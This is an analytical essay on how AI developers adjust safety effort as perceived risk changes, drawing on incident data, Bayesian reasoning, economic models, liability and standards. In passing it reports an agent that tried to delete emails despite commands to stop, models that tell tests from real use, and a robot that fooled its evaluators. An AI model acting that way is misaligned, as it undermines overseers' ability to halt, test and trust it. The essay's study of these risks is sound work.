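Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer to the truth. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but the number of users is a crude measure of exposure because one person may ask for a recipe while another lets an AI agent manage a company's email. A better denominator would be the number of tasks of each kind, or the hours agents work unsupervised. Much of this information is available only to developers.

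Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) tried a partial solution in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They sorted 1,339 incidents from the database by whether people had relied on an AI system without adequately checking it, then plotted the yearly number of such cases and their share of all incidents. The share shows whether overreliance cases are growing faster than other incidents, but not how likely a particular use of AI is to go wrong.

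A user needs to know that chance when deciding whether to check an answer. A government may care more about total harm, which can rise even as each use becomes safer.

### What a quiet period can show

If the incident count were perfect and a developer had seen no serious incident for years, the developer could reasonably lower its estimate of the risk, though perhaps not by much.

As an invented example, an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe, with a 0.1% chance of a serious incident each month, or dangerous, with a 2% chance. A quiet month is slightly more likely if the system is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these results:

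| Record so far | Probability that the system is dangerous | Chance of an incident next month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.05% |
| 12 quiet months | 44% | 0.94% |
| 60 quiet months | 24% | 0.56% |
| 60 quiet months, then an incident | 86% | 1.74% |

After five years without an incident, an observer's estimate of the risk falls by roughly half, and a single incident then triples it. If safety effort followed these estimates, it would fall slowly and jump after an accident, much as vaccination did around the measles outbreak in Texas. This pattern alone would not show that anyone had been careless, since the mistake is to relax more than the record justifies.

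The "rule of three" gives a rough limit on how much a quiet record justifies. If the chance of an incident is p each month, the chance of n quiet months in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a long quiet run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 300 months without an incident, the upper bound is about 1% a month, or 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11% a year. So even after 25 years without an incident, we cannot rule out an 11% chance of one in the next year. After only four years without an incident, the upper bound is about 53% a year.

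These are upper bounds, and the true risk could be far lower, but a lack of incidents alone does not show that it is. An observer may have other reasons to think the risk is that low, such as knowing how a system works.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every incident. If people notice only one in five, the upper bound on the risk of an incident after 300 months without a reported one is about 5% a month, or 46% a year.

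### Small incidents and rare catastrophes

The hundreds of AI incidents recorded each year provide plenty of evidence about common harms such as voice-cloning scams. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, an analyst has to extrapolate from small events to very large ones, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 incidents a year each cost at least $1 million, and that every tenfold increase in cost makes incidents ten times rarer. A $100 billion catastrophe is five tenfold steps up, so it would happen about once in 1,000 years. If each step made incidents 6.3 times rarer instead, it would happen about once a century, and if 15.8 times rarer, about once in 10,000 years. An estimate of this factor from 100 incidents has a margin of error about that wide, so one year's records would be consistent with all three answers.

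Even this assumes that catastrophes are larger versions of everyday incidents, and most of the 148 incidents in Atherton's list are not small versions of a catastrophe. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence for 25, and errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records for 19. A thousand invented court citations provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon. Small incidents are more informative when they share a cause with the feared disaster. For example, one agent reportedly tried to delete a researcher's emails despite commands to stop, which is some evidence about whether people could halt a more powerful agent. Only 11 of the 148 incidents fall into the category that covers agents and cybersecurity.

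With so little direct evidence, researchers turn to expert judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in several rounds, so that they could read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if governments and organisations took no further measures against them. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

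It will take a long time to learn from experience whether the experts are right. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. By the same method as the rule of three, it would take about 142 years without a catastrophe to rule out a risk that high. After a decade without a catastrophe, a developer could still either believe the experts or dismiss them.

### How new models make old records less useful

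A doctor can use decades of measles records because the virus is about as dangerous now as it was then. Some pathogens change, as influenza and Covid-19 show, but people rarely redesign them to be more capable. AI developers do this to their models several times a year. A new model may be better at refusing harmful requests and also better at carrying out a cyberattack, so the baseline hazard can rise or fall.

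This greatly weakens the evidence from a quiet period. If a company replaces its model every six months and only the current model's record counts, the upper bound never falls below about 39% a month. Throwing away all earlier experience is too strict, since successive models have much in common. Suppose instead that each model's record counts half as much as its successor's. The total is then worth 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 12 however long the industry stays quiet. The upper bound would be about 22% a month. (This is a rough illustration, because nobody knows the right discount.)

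AI failures can also be harder to detect than infections. A person can carry HIV for years without symptoms, but a blood test will find it, and untreated infection eventually makes most people ill. Nobody has an equivalent test for hidden flaws in a model, and a failure may leave no obvious victim. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it labelled "critical" until months after they happened. During those months, a developer or regulator who judged risk by known incidents would have underestimated it.

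### Judging risk by tests and forecasts

Developers test models before release, monitor how people use them and forecast what the next models will be able to do, so they can learn about risks without waiting for accidents. But models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this could leave dangerous capabilities undetected before release. Still, a developer with good tests and forecasts could become more careful during a period without incidents.

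In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic based a safety decision on forecasts. On 10 November it amended its S-1, the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. In the amended filing, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing and explains the threshold.

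Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. AI's contribution to research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A day before the amendment, Anthropic said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

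Zinner's reason for including expectations is that much of the evidence arrives late. By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them has already happened. In its original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened to it before.

An outside review illustrates the delay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling,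 and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. If it had, nearly four months passed before the company announced it.

A person in Philipson's model responds to the current prevalence of a disease. A developer that acts on expected risk would instead respond to the hazard it expects when its safeguards are ready. The difference is large when the hazard grows quickly. Suppose the hazard doubles every six months, the latest reliable data are six months old, and new safeguards take six months to build. Safeguards designed for the hazard in the data will be adequate for only a quarter of the hazard the developer faces when they are finished.

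This gives a way to tell the two kinds of developer apart. Developers who respond to observed risk should adjust their safety effort as the incident record changes. Those who respond to expected risk should adjust it as test results and forecasts change, sometimes before anything has gone wrong. They could also reduce it without any change in the incident record if their forecasts became more optimistic.

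Anthropic's statement is better evidence about the company's beliefs than about its safety effort. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications" after meeting the threshold. On 30 November its chief executive announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is consistent with a response to expected risk, though public pressure or earlier incidents could also have contributed.

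The filing was also not written mainly for safety purposes. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to warn investors about risks, and a claim that AI is speeding up research may attract some investors.

Outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what went into it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Zinner adds that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public unable to judge whether the company's expectations are too high or too low.

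Acting on a wrong forecast also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Developers face a similar choice when they decide how much to spend on a danger that nobody has yet observed.

### A false sense of security

Safety work can make AI seem safer than it is. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "false sense of security problem". They focus on alignment, which they define as how far AI systems act as their developers intended. Work on alignment may lead developers, regulators or the public to underestimate the likelihood of accidents and misuse, and so to skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. This differs from taking fewer precautions because the risk has actually fallen.

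Guest and colleagues describe three ways it could happen. The first is that a system looks aligned when it isn't. In one experiment, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. Similarly, a developer may think it has blocked misuse until users find a way around the safeguards.

The second is that a technique works on today's systems but not on more capable ones. People may then conclude that AI is safe in general when the risk is only temporarily low. Guest and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in 2023. They suggest that Microsoft could have made the problem less blatant with existing training methods, but that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. The episode did little harm and made more people aware of the problem, and those methods might not have worked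 on later systems.

The third is "safety-washing", in which a company does work meant more to look like safety than to reduce risk. This could improve its reputation or help it avoid regulation, and would make the real risk harder for everyone else to judge.

When a safeguard prevents mostly visible failures, people who rely on the visible record can overestimate how much it helped. Suppose a system causes 100 failures a year, of which people notice 80, and a new safeguard prevents 90% of the noticeable failures but none of the hidden ones. Noticed failures fall by 90%, from 80 to 8, while total failures fall by 72%, from 100 to 28. The system is much safer, but people now notice fewer than a third of its failures.

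Guest and colleagues offer arguments and examples but don't measure how often this happens. They recommend that outside auditors assess high-risk systems, and that researchers say whether a technique is likely to keep working as models become more capable. They also want developers to be able to restrict or withdraw a system after release, for example by running it on their own servers instead of giving out copies. That limits the damage from misjudging a system's safety, provided someone notices the failure in time.

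## How a developer's safety effort responds to lower risk

When a developer sees the risk fall, it can maintain its safety effort and get the full reduction in risk, or cut effort and save money. How far it cuts depends on how effort reduces risk. Under one common formula for that relationship, the cut cancels part of the safety gain, while under another it cancels the entire gain.

Suppose that what the developer releases stays the same. Let L be the loss that the firm itself bears from an accident, which may be less than the total harm, and let c be the price of a unit of safety effort. The developer chooses its effort, e, to minimise

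c·e + L·r,

where r is the residual risk. It adds effort until the next unit costs as much as the expected loss it would prevent. The derivation below is original, though it starts from standard formulas for r. In the examples, which use invented numbers, a unit of effort costs $1 million, an accident costs the firm $1 billion, and each risk is the chance of an accident in a year.

### When part of the safety gain survives

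In the first case, residual risk is θ/e^β, so a 1% increase in effort lowers it by about β%. (This β measures how well effort works and has nothing to do with infectivity.) The developer's total cost is lowest when

e = (βLθ/c)^(1/(1+β)).

The elasticity of effort with respect to the baseline hazard is therefore 1/(1+β). When effort adjusts this way, residual risk, θ/e^β, has the same elasticity.

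With β = 1 and a baseline hazard of 10%, the developer buys 10 units of effort and the residual risk is 1%. If the hazard halves to 5%, effort falls by 29% to about 7.1 units, and residual risk also falls by 29%, to 0.71%. Residual risk would have fallen by 50% if effort had stayed the same, so the cut in effort cancels about two-fifths of the safety gain. The cut makes sense for the developer because its spending and expected losses now total $14.1 million a year, compared with $15 million if it had kept its effort at 10 units.

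| β | Fall in both effort and residual risk when the hazard halves | Share of the safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 26% |
| 1 | 29% | 41% |
| 2 | 21% | 59% |
| 3 | 16% | 68% |

When safety effort is more effective, the developer cuts it less in response to lower risk, but a cut of a given size does more harm. A small cut in the safety budget can therefore offset most of an improvement in safety.

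Researchers know little about the value of β for AI. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model companies that divide computing resources between safety and performance. They assume that the odds against a disaster grow as a power of the resources used for safety, which is nearly the same as the formula here when disasters are unlikely. They cite results on some AI safety benchmarks that fit this pattern, but say there is far less research on how safety scales than on how performance does. Their examples use an exponent of 0.5, which corresponds to the first row of the table.

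### When the whole gain disappears

In the second case, residual risk is θ·exp(−e), so each unit of effort removes 63% of whatever risk remains. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) gives a reason to expect roughly this pattern. An attack succeeds only by getting past every safeguard, so if safeguards fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Two independent filters that each miss a tenth of harmful requests would together miss one in a hundred. Real filters may share weaknesses, in which case the second adds less protection.

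The developer stops adding effort when c = Lθ·exp(−e). The right-hand side is L times the residual risk, so the residual risk equals c/L whenever the developer makes any effort. In the example, c/L is 0.1%.

| Baseline hazard | Effort chosen | Residual risk | Residual risk if effort had stayed at 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.05% | 0 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

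When the hazard falls from 10% to 1%, the developer halves its safety effort, and an accident remains just as likely as before. The only benefit is the $2.3 million a year the developer saves. Once the hazard is below 0.1%, even a little effort costs more than it saves, so the developer makes none. Any further fall in the hazard then fully reduces the risk of an accident, because there is no effort left to cut.

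This stopping point resembles the reservation prevalence in Philipson's model, but a person in that model drops protection all at once, so their risk jumps. The developer's effort shrinks gradually to zero, without a jump in risk.

The jump returns if a firm can only add or cut safety effort in large amounts. Suppose the only option is a safety team that costs $5 million a year and removes 90% of the hazard. The team is worth its cost as long as the hazard is above about 0.56%. If the hazard falls just below that level, the firm disbands the team and the residual risk rises tenfold, from 0.056% to 0.56%.

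Safety research can also lower the unit cost of effort, c, instead of the hazard. If c halves in the second case, so does residual risk. At a hazard of 10%, the developer then buys 15% more effort but spends less in total. An outside researcher could therefore reduce risk more by publishing a cheaper testing method than by removing a hazard that the developer would have dealt with anyway.

Measures that limit the damage from an accident, the counterpart of treating a disease, lower L instead. If they halve L in the second case, accidents become twice as common but each causes half the loss, so the firm's expected loss stays the same. In the first case with β = 1, accidents become 41% more common, but the expected loss falls by 29%.

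### Why the two formulas disagree

In both formulas, residual risk is the baseline hazard multiplied by g(e), the share of the hazard that remains after effort e. At the optimum,

residual risk = (c/L) / (−g′(e)/g(e)).

The expression −g′(e)/g(e) is the rate at which extra effort removes the remaining risk. In the first formula this rate is β/e, which rises as effort falls, so the developer stops cutting effort before the whole reduction in risk is lost. In the second formula the rate is constant, and the developer keeps cutting effort until risk returns to its original level.

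A lower hazard can increase residual risk if effort becomes less effective as it shrinks, which might happen if safeguards work only in combination. For example, suppose that a fraction g(e) = exp(−e²/2) of the hazard remains after e units of effort. When the hazard falls from 3% to 0.37%, the developer cuts its effort from three units to two, and residual risk rises from 0.033% to 0.05%.

Lelarge's argument suggests that a lower hazard rarely raises the risk. A firm choosing among independent safeguards would buy the most cost-effective first and drop the least cost-effective first, so the last one it keeps is at least as cost-effective as those it dropped. If the firm can also scale each safeguard up or down gradually, as Lelarge assumes in this part of the argument, a lower hazard cannot raise the risk. But it still can if the firm must keep or drop a safeguard whole, as with the $5 million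 safety team.

Some models of AI risk fall between the two formulas. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the hazard falls exponentially as safety knowledge grows, but extra computing power adds to that knowledge with diminishing returns. Gan holds safety effort fixed, so the paper does not calculate how much a developer would cut it. The equation above implies that a cut would cancel part of the gain.

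Effort may also be unable to remove some of the risk. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, asks how much a whole society should spend to avoid extinction caused by AI. In his main example, half of the risk remains however much society spends, while the other half falls exponentially as spending rises. Lowering the initial risk from 1% to 0.5% reduces the best level of spending from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP.

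Under Jones's formula, the removable part of the risk then falls by only about 16%, because lower spending cancels most of the gain. The other part halves, since spending does not affect it. Total risk falls by about 41%, close to the 50% drop that would have occurred if spending had not changed. Jones also finds that spending nothing is sometimes best, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

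### When the developer misjudges the improvement

A developer acts on the risk it perceives, which it may judge from incidents, tests or forecasts. Suppose, in the first case with β = 1, that a new safeguard halves the actual hazard from 10% to 5%, but the developer believes it has fallen by 90%, to 1%. The developer then cuts its effort from 10 units to about 3.2, and residual risk rises by 58%, from 1% to about 1.6%, even though the safeguard halved the hazard.

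When the actual hazard halves, this error raises risk only if the developer believes the hazard has fallen by more than 75%. In the second case, residual risk equals c/L multiplied by the ratio of actual to perceived hazard, so the same mistake makes an accident five times as likely, and any overestimate of the improvement increases the risk. A developer who fails to notice the improvement keeps up its effort and gets the full benefit.

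Household products provide some evidence of such mistakes. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi found that poisoning rates did not fall for products that came with safety caps. He attributed this partly to parents becoming less careful, for example by leaving the caps off, and called it a "lulling effect". Poisonings from related products without caps increased. A developer could make a similar mistake if a good filter for one kind of misuse made it less careful about others.

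*The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions* (Viscusi and Cavallo, 1994) later found a better outcome in a study of how 200 people reacted to child-resistant cigarette lighters. People thought the new lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement. The benefit of the safer design outweighed the loss of caution. Both studies are about consumers, who have less information than a developer with its own test results.

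### Computer security and safety training

The first formula is close to one that economists use to study computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm deciding how much to spend to protect something like a customer list. Its vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack would succeed without extra spending. If the firm spends z, the chance falls to

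v/(αz + 1)^β,

where α and β measure how productive the spending is. This is the first formula with αz + 1 in place of e, and the 1 can represent protection the firm already has.

Existing protection makes the budget more sensitive to risk. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a breach would cost $400,000, β is 1 and α is 0.00001. A completely vulnerable firm spends $100,000. If its vulnerability halves, it spends $41,421, which is 59% less, yet the chance of a breach still falls by 29%. (Gordon and Loeb print $41,421 beside a vulnerability of 52%, but it fits 50%.) At a vulnerability of 25% or less, the firm spends nothing. A developer whose systems already have basic safeguards might likewise cut its safety budget by far more than 29% when the hazard halves.

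Lower risk can also increase spending. Gordon and Loeb's second formula, v^(αz+1), describes information that becomes very expensive to protect when it is highly vulnerable. With the same α and potential loss, the firm spends nothing if its vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. If vulnerability falls from 80% to 50%, spending rises from zero to about $47,000, which lowers the chance of a breach to 36%.

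A developer might give up on a safeguard that any determined user can defeat, but invest in it once a technical advance makes it worth improving. This resembles the fatalism in Kremer's model of HIV. Lelarge shows that if an extra dollar removes at least as much risk from a more vulnerable system as from a less vulnerable one, spending never falls as vulnerability rises.

Under both of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, a firm should spend at most about 37% of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing. Lelarge extends this limit to any formula in which extra spending removes a constant or shrinking share of the remaining risk. A developer that expected to lose $10 million a year to accidents without prevention would therefore spend at most about $3.7 million a year on preventing them.

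The limit does not apply to catastrophes. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm cares only about its average loss, which they consider unrealistic when a loss could be enormous. A firm that especially feared large losses would spend more. The University of Maryland (2007), where both economists worked, says tests have "at least partially confirmed" the model in several settings, but those tests concerned information security.

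Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses similar mathematics for AI. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. The chatbot may give customers bad legal advice, which damages an agency's reputation. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/n^β,

where n is the amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the added cost of imperfect training. Tsoy bases this on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data, and notes that it is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas. The amount of training a firm wants has an elasticity of 1/(1+β) with respect to b, as in the first case above.

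Safety training by the model's provider also counts towards n, and firms reduce their own training by the same amount. Suppose a travel agency wants 100 units of training in total and the provider's work counts as 40 of those units, so the agency adds 60. If the provider's contribution rises to 70, the agency adds only 30, and the chatbot is no safer. The chatbot becomes safer only once the provider's contribution exceeds 100, when the agency has already stopped its own training. Tsoy shows that this holds for any formula in which more training always helps, but with diminishing returns.

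Help from others can therefore do less for safety than a lower baseline hazard. In the first case, a lower hazard always reduces the risk somewhat, but extra work by the provider doesn't reduce it until that work has replaced all of the agency's work. The provider may still find the extra work worthwhile because it benefits every firm that uses the model.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency can see how often its chatbot gives bad advice and adjust the chatbot's training. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes, so a developer's effort to prevent them depends much more on what it believes about the risk.

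### Safety effort that survives a fall in risk

The results so far treat safety effort purely as a cost, but some safety work also makes a product better. Jensen and colleagues discuss the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an equivalent unsafe one. This tax can be small or absent when customers value only safe systems. For example, few people would buy a driverless car that performs well but isn't safe.

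In the second case, suppose the first two units of effort pay for themselves by increasing sales. The developer's effort then never falls below two units. When the hazard is 0.05%, residual risk is about 0.007%, whereas it would equal the hazard if effort stopped.

The developer's mix of safety work still changes. At a hazard of 10%, it buys 4.6 units, of which two pay for themselves through sales. At 1%, it buys 2.3 units, so nearly all of that effort also helps sell the product. A company could keep a large safety department while dropping most of the work that customers do not pay for. Customers are likely to pay for fewer wrong answers, but less likely to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

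Developers may also be slow to cut effort. Gordon and Loeb note that dismissing security staff and selling equipment takes time and may be expensive. Suppose the hazard halves and a developer wants to cut effort by 29%, but only by not replacing the 10% of its safety staff who leave each year. The cut takes just over three years. Residual risk halves at first, then rises gradually as the team shrinks. If the hazard later returns to its old level, residual risk will be 41% above its original level until the developer rebuilds the team.

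Computing power is easier to redirect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" divided among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also says demand has historically exceeded capacity, so any computing power taken from safety work would have an immediate use elsewhere. But it warns in the same filing that leased or dedicated infrastructure may not suit its later needs, which suggests that some of it is harder to repurpose.

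Rapid growth can hide a developer's response to lower risk. If a developer had planned to double its safety computing power this year but cut the planned total by about 29% because risk fell, its safety computing power would still grow by about 41%. Outsiders who saw this increase could easily miss the cut.

The harm from a cut in safety effort can also take time to appear, because a developer keeps the safety knowledge it already has. In Gan's model of competing companies, half of normal safety learning continues without dedicated computing power. In the model, a company that stopped using computing power for safety research for a year would face a hazard about 67% higher at every later level of capability than if it had continued.

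A developer that cares about harm to the public as well as its own losses acts as if L were larger. This conviction raises its effort at any given hazard but does not by itself prevent crowding out. In the first case, the elasticity stays the same. In the second case, a tenfold increase in L lowers residual risk from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the developer still cuts effort when the hazard falls, so the risk stays at 0.01%. Conviction preserves the whole gain from a lower hazard only if it leads the developer to keep its effort fixed.

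The effect of a formal commitment depends on what the developer promises. If it commits to a fixed amount of effort, a lower hazard reduces the risk without any offsetting cut in effort. If it commits only to keep risk below a ceiling, it can cut effort until the risk is back at the ceiling. In the first β = 1 case, with a ceiling of 1%, halving the hazard from 10% to 5% lets the developer halve its effort, a bigger cut than the 29% it would choose without the ceiling. According to Gan's paper on computing power, the AI Futures Project has proposed both kinds of rule: a minimum share of computing power for safety research and a monthly ceiling on risk.

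Minimum effort rules also have weaknesses. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence. That amount is fixed, so its share of the total shrinks as the company adds capacity. Gan notes that it is hard to tell safety research from capability research, so a company could meet a minimum share by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

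## Why a firm is not like a person avoiding infection

In the calculations above, L was the loss that the firm itself would bear from an accident. A person who skips protection against a disease risks falling ill themselves, so their own loss is large. But most of the harm from an AI accident could fall on people outside the firm. The firm bears a loss only if victims sue, customers leave, regulators act, or the accident hurts its own staff or owners.

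Disease has an externality too, because infected people infect others. But when prevalence is stable, each infected person infects about one other. Counting only those two infections and not later ones in the chain, someone who thinks only of their own health still takes account of roughly half the harm. An AI developer may bear far less than half the harm it causes.

### A firm that bears 5% of the harm

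Suppose an accident would cause $20 billion of harm and the firm would bear 5% of it, or $1 billion. As in the first case with β = 1, the baseline hazard is 10% a year and a unit of effort costs $1 million. The total cost below is the firm's safety spending plus the expected harm to everyone.

| Share of the harm the firm bears | Effort chosen | Yearly chance of an accident | Total cost per year |
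|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 units | 1% | $210 million |
| 10% | 14 units | 0.71% | $156 million |
| 50% | 32 units | 0.32% | $95 million |
| 100% | 45 units | 0.22% | $89 million |

Under the first formula, a firm that bears 5% of the harm from an accident does less than a quarter of the safety work that would be best for everyone, while a firm that bears half comes close to the best result. Under the second formula, in which each unit of effort removes 63% of the remaining risk, the 5% firm puts in 4.6 units instead of the best level of 7.6, which makes an accident 20 times as likely.

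Crowding out also looks worse when other people bear the harm. When the hazard halves, the firm gains about $0.9 million a year by cutting its safety effort, but the cut raises the expected harm to everyone else by about $39 million a year.

Effort in this example depends on the hazard multiplied by the firm's share of the harm, so it can change when the hazard does not. If a court ruling raises the share from 5% to 10%, effort rises by 41%, although the system is no more dangerous. If the hazard doubles while a new law halves the firm's share, effort stays at 10 units and the chance of an accident doubles to 2%. Higher safety spending after a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that a developer has changed its mind about the risk.

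The people who make a firm's decisions may bear even less of the loss from an accident than the firm does. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) points out that managers often stay in their jobs for only a few years. They therefore have little reason to spend money preventing an accident that would probably happen after they leave. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm that mainly fears commercial failure takes too little care, while one that mainly fears ruinous damages may take too much. Trout puts many AI startups in the first group because they lose money and must grow quickly to keep their investors.

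Even a disaster that would hit the owners themselves may not restrain them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, S the share of its value that goes to the company that comes second, and I the cost of deploying it. Deploying first pays if V is at least

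I / (π(1 − 2S)).

The damage from a catastrophe does not appear in this formula. Both companies would suffer it whichever of them deployed, so it cancels out when the leader compares going first with coming second. The cancellation assumes that the rival would deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If the leader's restraint would persuade the rival to wait, the damage would affect the comparison.

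### Harms that restore caution and harms that do not

When protection against a disease lapses, cases return and people become careful again, as some Texas parents did during the measles outbreak. This correction works best for AI when harm is frequent, visible, traceable to a developer and small enough to survive.

| Kind of harm | Example | What comes back to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors that customers notice | A chatbot invents a company policy | Complaints and lost sales, soon |
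| Visible harm to outsiders | Fake intimate images of real people | Little, unless the law or bad publicity intervenes |
| Slow or scattered harm | Chatbots gradually reinforce some users' delusions | A weak signal, perhaps years later |
| Catastrophe at the first occurrence | An AI agent disables critical infrastructure | A very strong signal, but too late |

Trout expects competition to deal with much of the first kind, because a company that made its models reliable would win customers who now hesitate to use them for important work. Bengio and colleagues describe a market failure for the other kinds, in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or fall on third parties. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful competitor.

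In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning experts wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. When the question's examples included biased decisions, a more everyday harm, fewer said the priority should be "much more" than it is. Trout infers that companies particularly neglect catastrophic risks, though the survey measured experts' opinions, not companies' spending.

When harms are rare, developers can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Suppose ten developers each cut their safety effort, and each one's chance of causing a catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 1% a year. After ten years, about nine of them will have caused no catastrophe, and they will have had lower costs than their more careful competitors.

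A single accident can revive caution in an industry that survives it, as happened in American nuclear power. According to Trout, plant owners realised after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that one careless operator could ruin all their reputations. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, which Trout considers unusually effective self-regulation. Before the accident, each operator could benefit from the others' good name without contributing to it. AI developers are now in a similar position, and their first major accident could be much worse than Three Mile Island.

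### When the provider earns too little from safety

A company can also underinvest in safety because others receive the benefit. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies use a chatbot built on another company's language model, and the agencies pay for safety accidents. The language model's provider has no liability and loses no reputation. It gains from safety training only because agencies will pay higher fees for a safer language model, and it keeps part of that gain after bargaining.

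Suppose the agencies pay by subscription, the provider's bargaining power lets it keep half the gain, and its training data suit the agencies' tasks imperfectly, with a transfer exponent of 0.5. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider then does only a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the whole industry's profit. As long as the agencies still do their own safety training, they make up the shortfall, so the chatbot is no less safe, but making it safe costs more. Once the agencies have stopped, a shortfall by the provider can make the chatbot less safe.

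Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But competition also lowers their profits, which can reduce their total investment in safety. The model leaves out catastrophes, so it can't show that competition protects the public from them.

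### Minimum standards

A legal minimum can keep safety effort from falling when perceived risk falls. If the law requires the firm in the first example to buy 45 units, it must buy them whether it believes the hazard is 10% or 1%, even after a year without accidents.

The rule can also require too much effort or too little. If the hazard really falls to 1%, the best effort is about 14 units and the requirement wastes about $21 million a year. If a new model raises the hazard to 40%, the best effort is about 89 units, but the firm will still do only 45. Bengio and colleagues note that major laws usually take years to pass, while AI capabilities improve from month to month.

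The standard's effect depends on which company has to meet it. If the provider must do more training, the travel agencies may do less of their own, which leaves the chatbot no safer. A rule for the finished chatbot avoids this, because an agency that wanted 100 units of training in total would have to reach 120 if the law required it. Neither rule reduces safety in Tsoy's model, but Tsoy cites a model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari in which weak regulation does.

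Even when strict standards work, they may lead agencies not to use the language model or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is unrealistic for safety work that inspectors find hard to measure. Subsidies would avoid the loss of profit but need public money, and they help most when they go to whichever company's training determines how safe the chatbot is.

### Liability

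Liability makes the firm bear more of the harm, so it does more safety work at any given level of perceived risk. But liability, like a developer's own concern for the public, does not by itself prevent crowding out.

It also works only if victims can identify who harmed them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that places dozens of orders before anyone checks, affecting suppliers and competitors who never agreed to its use. Without a record linking the agent's decisions to its actions, a court cannot divide the blame. Bengio and colleagues add that responsibility may be spread among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user.

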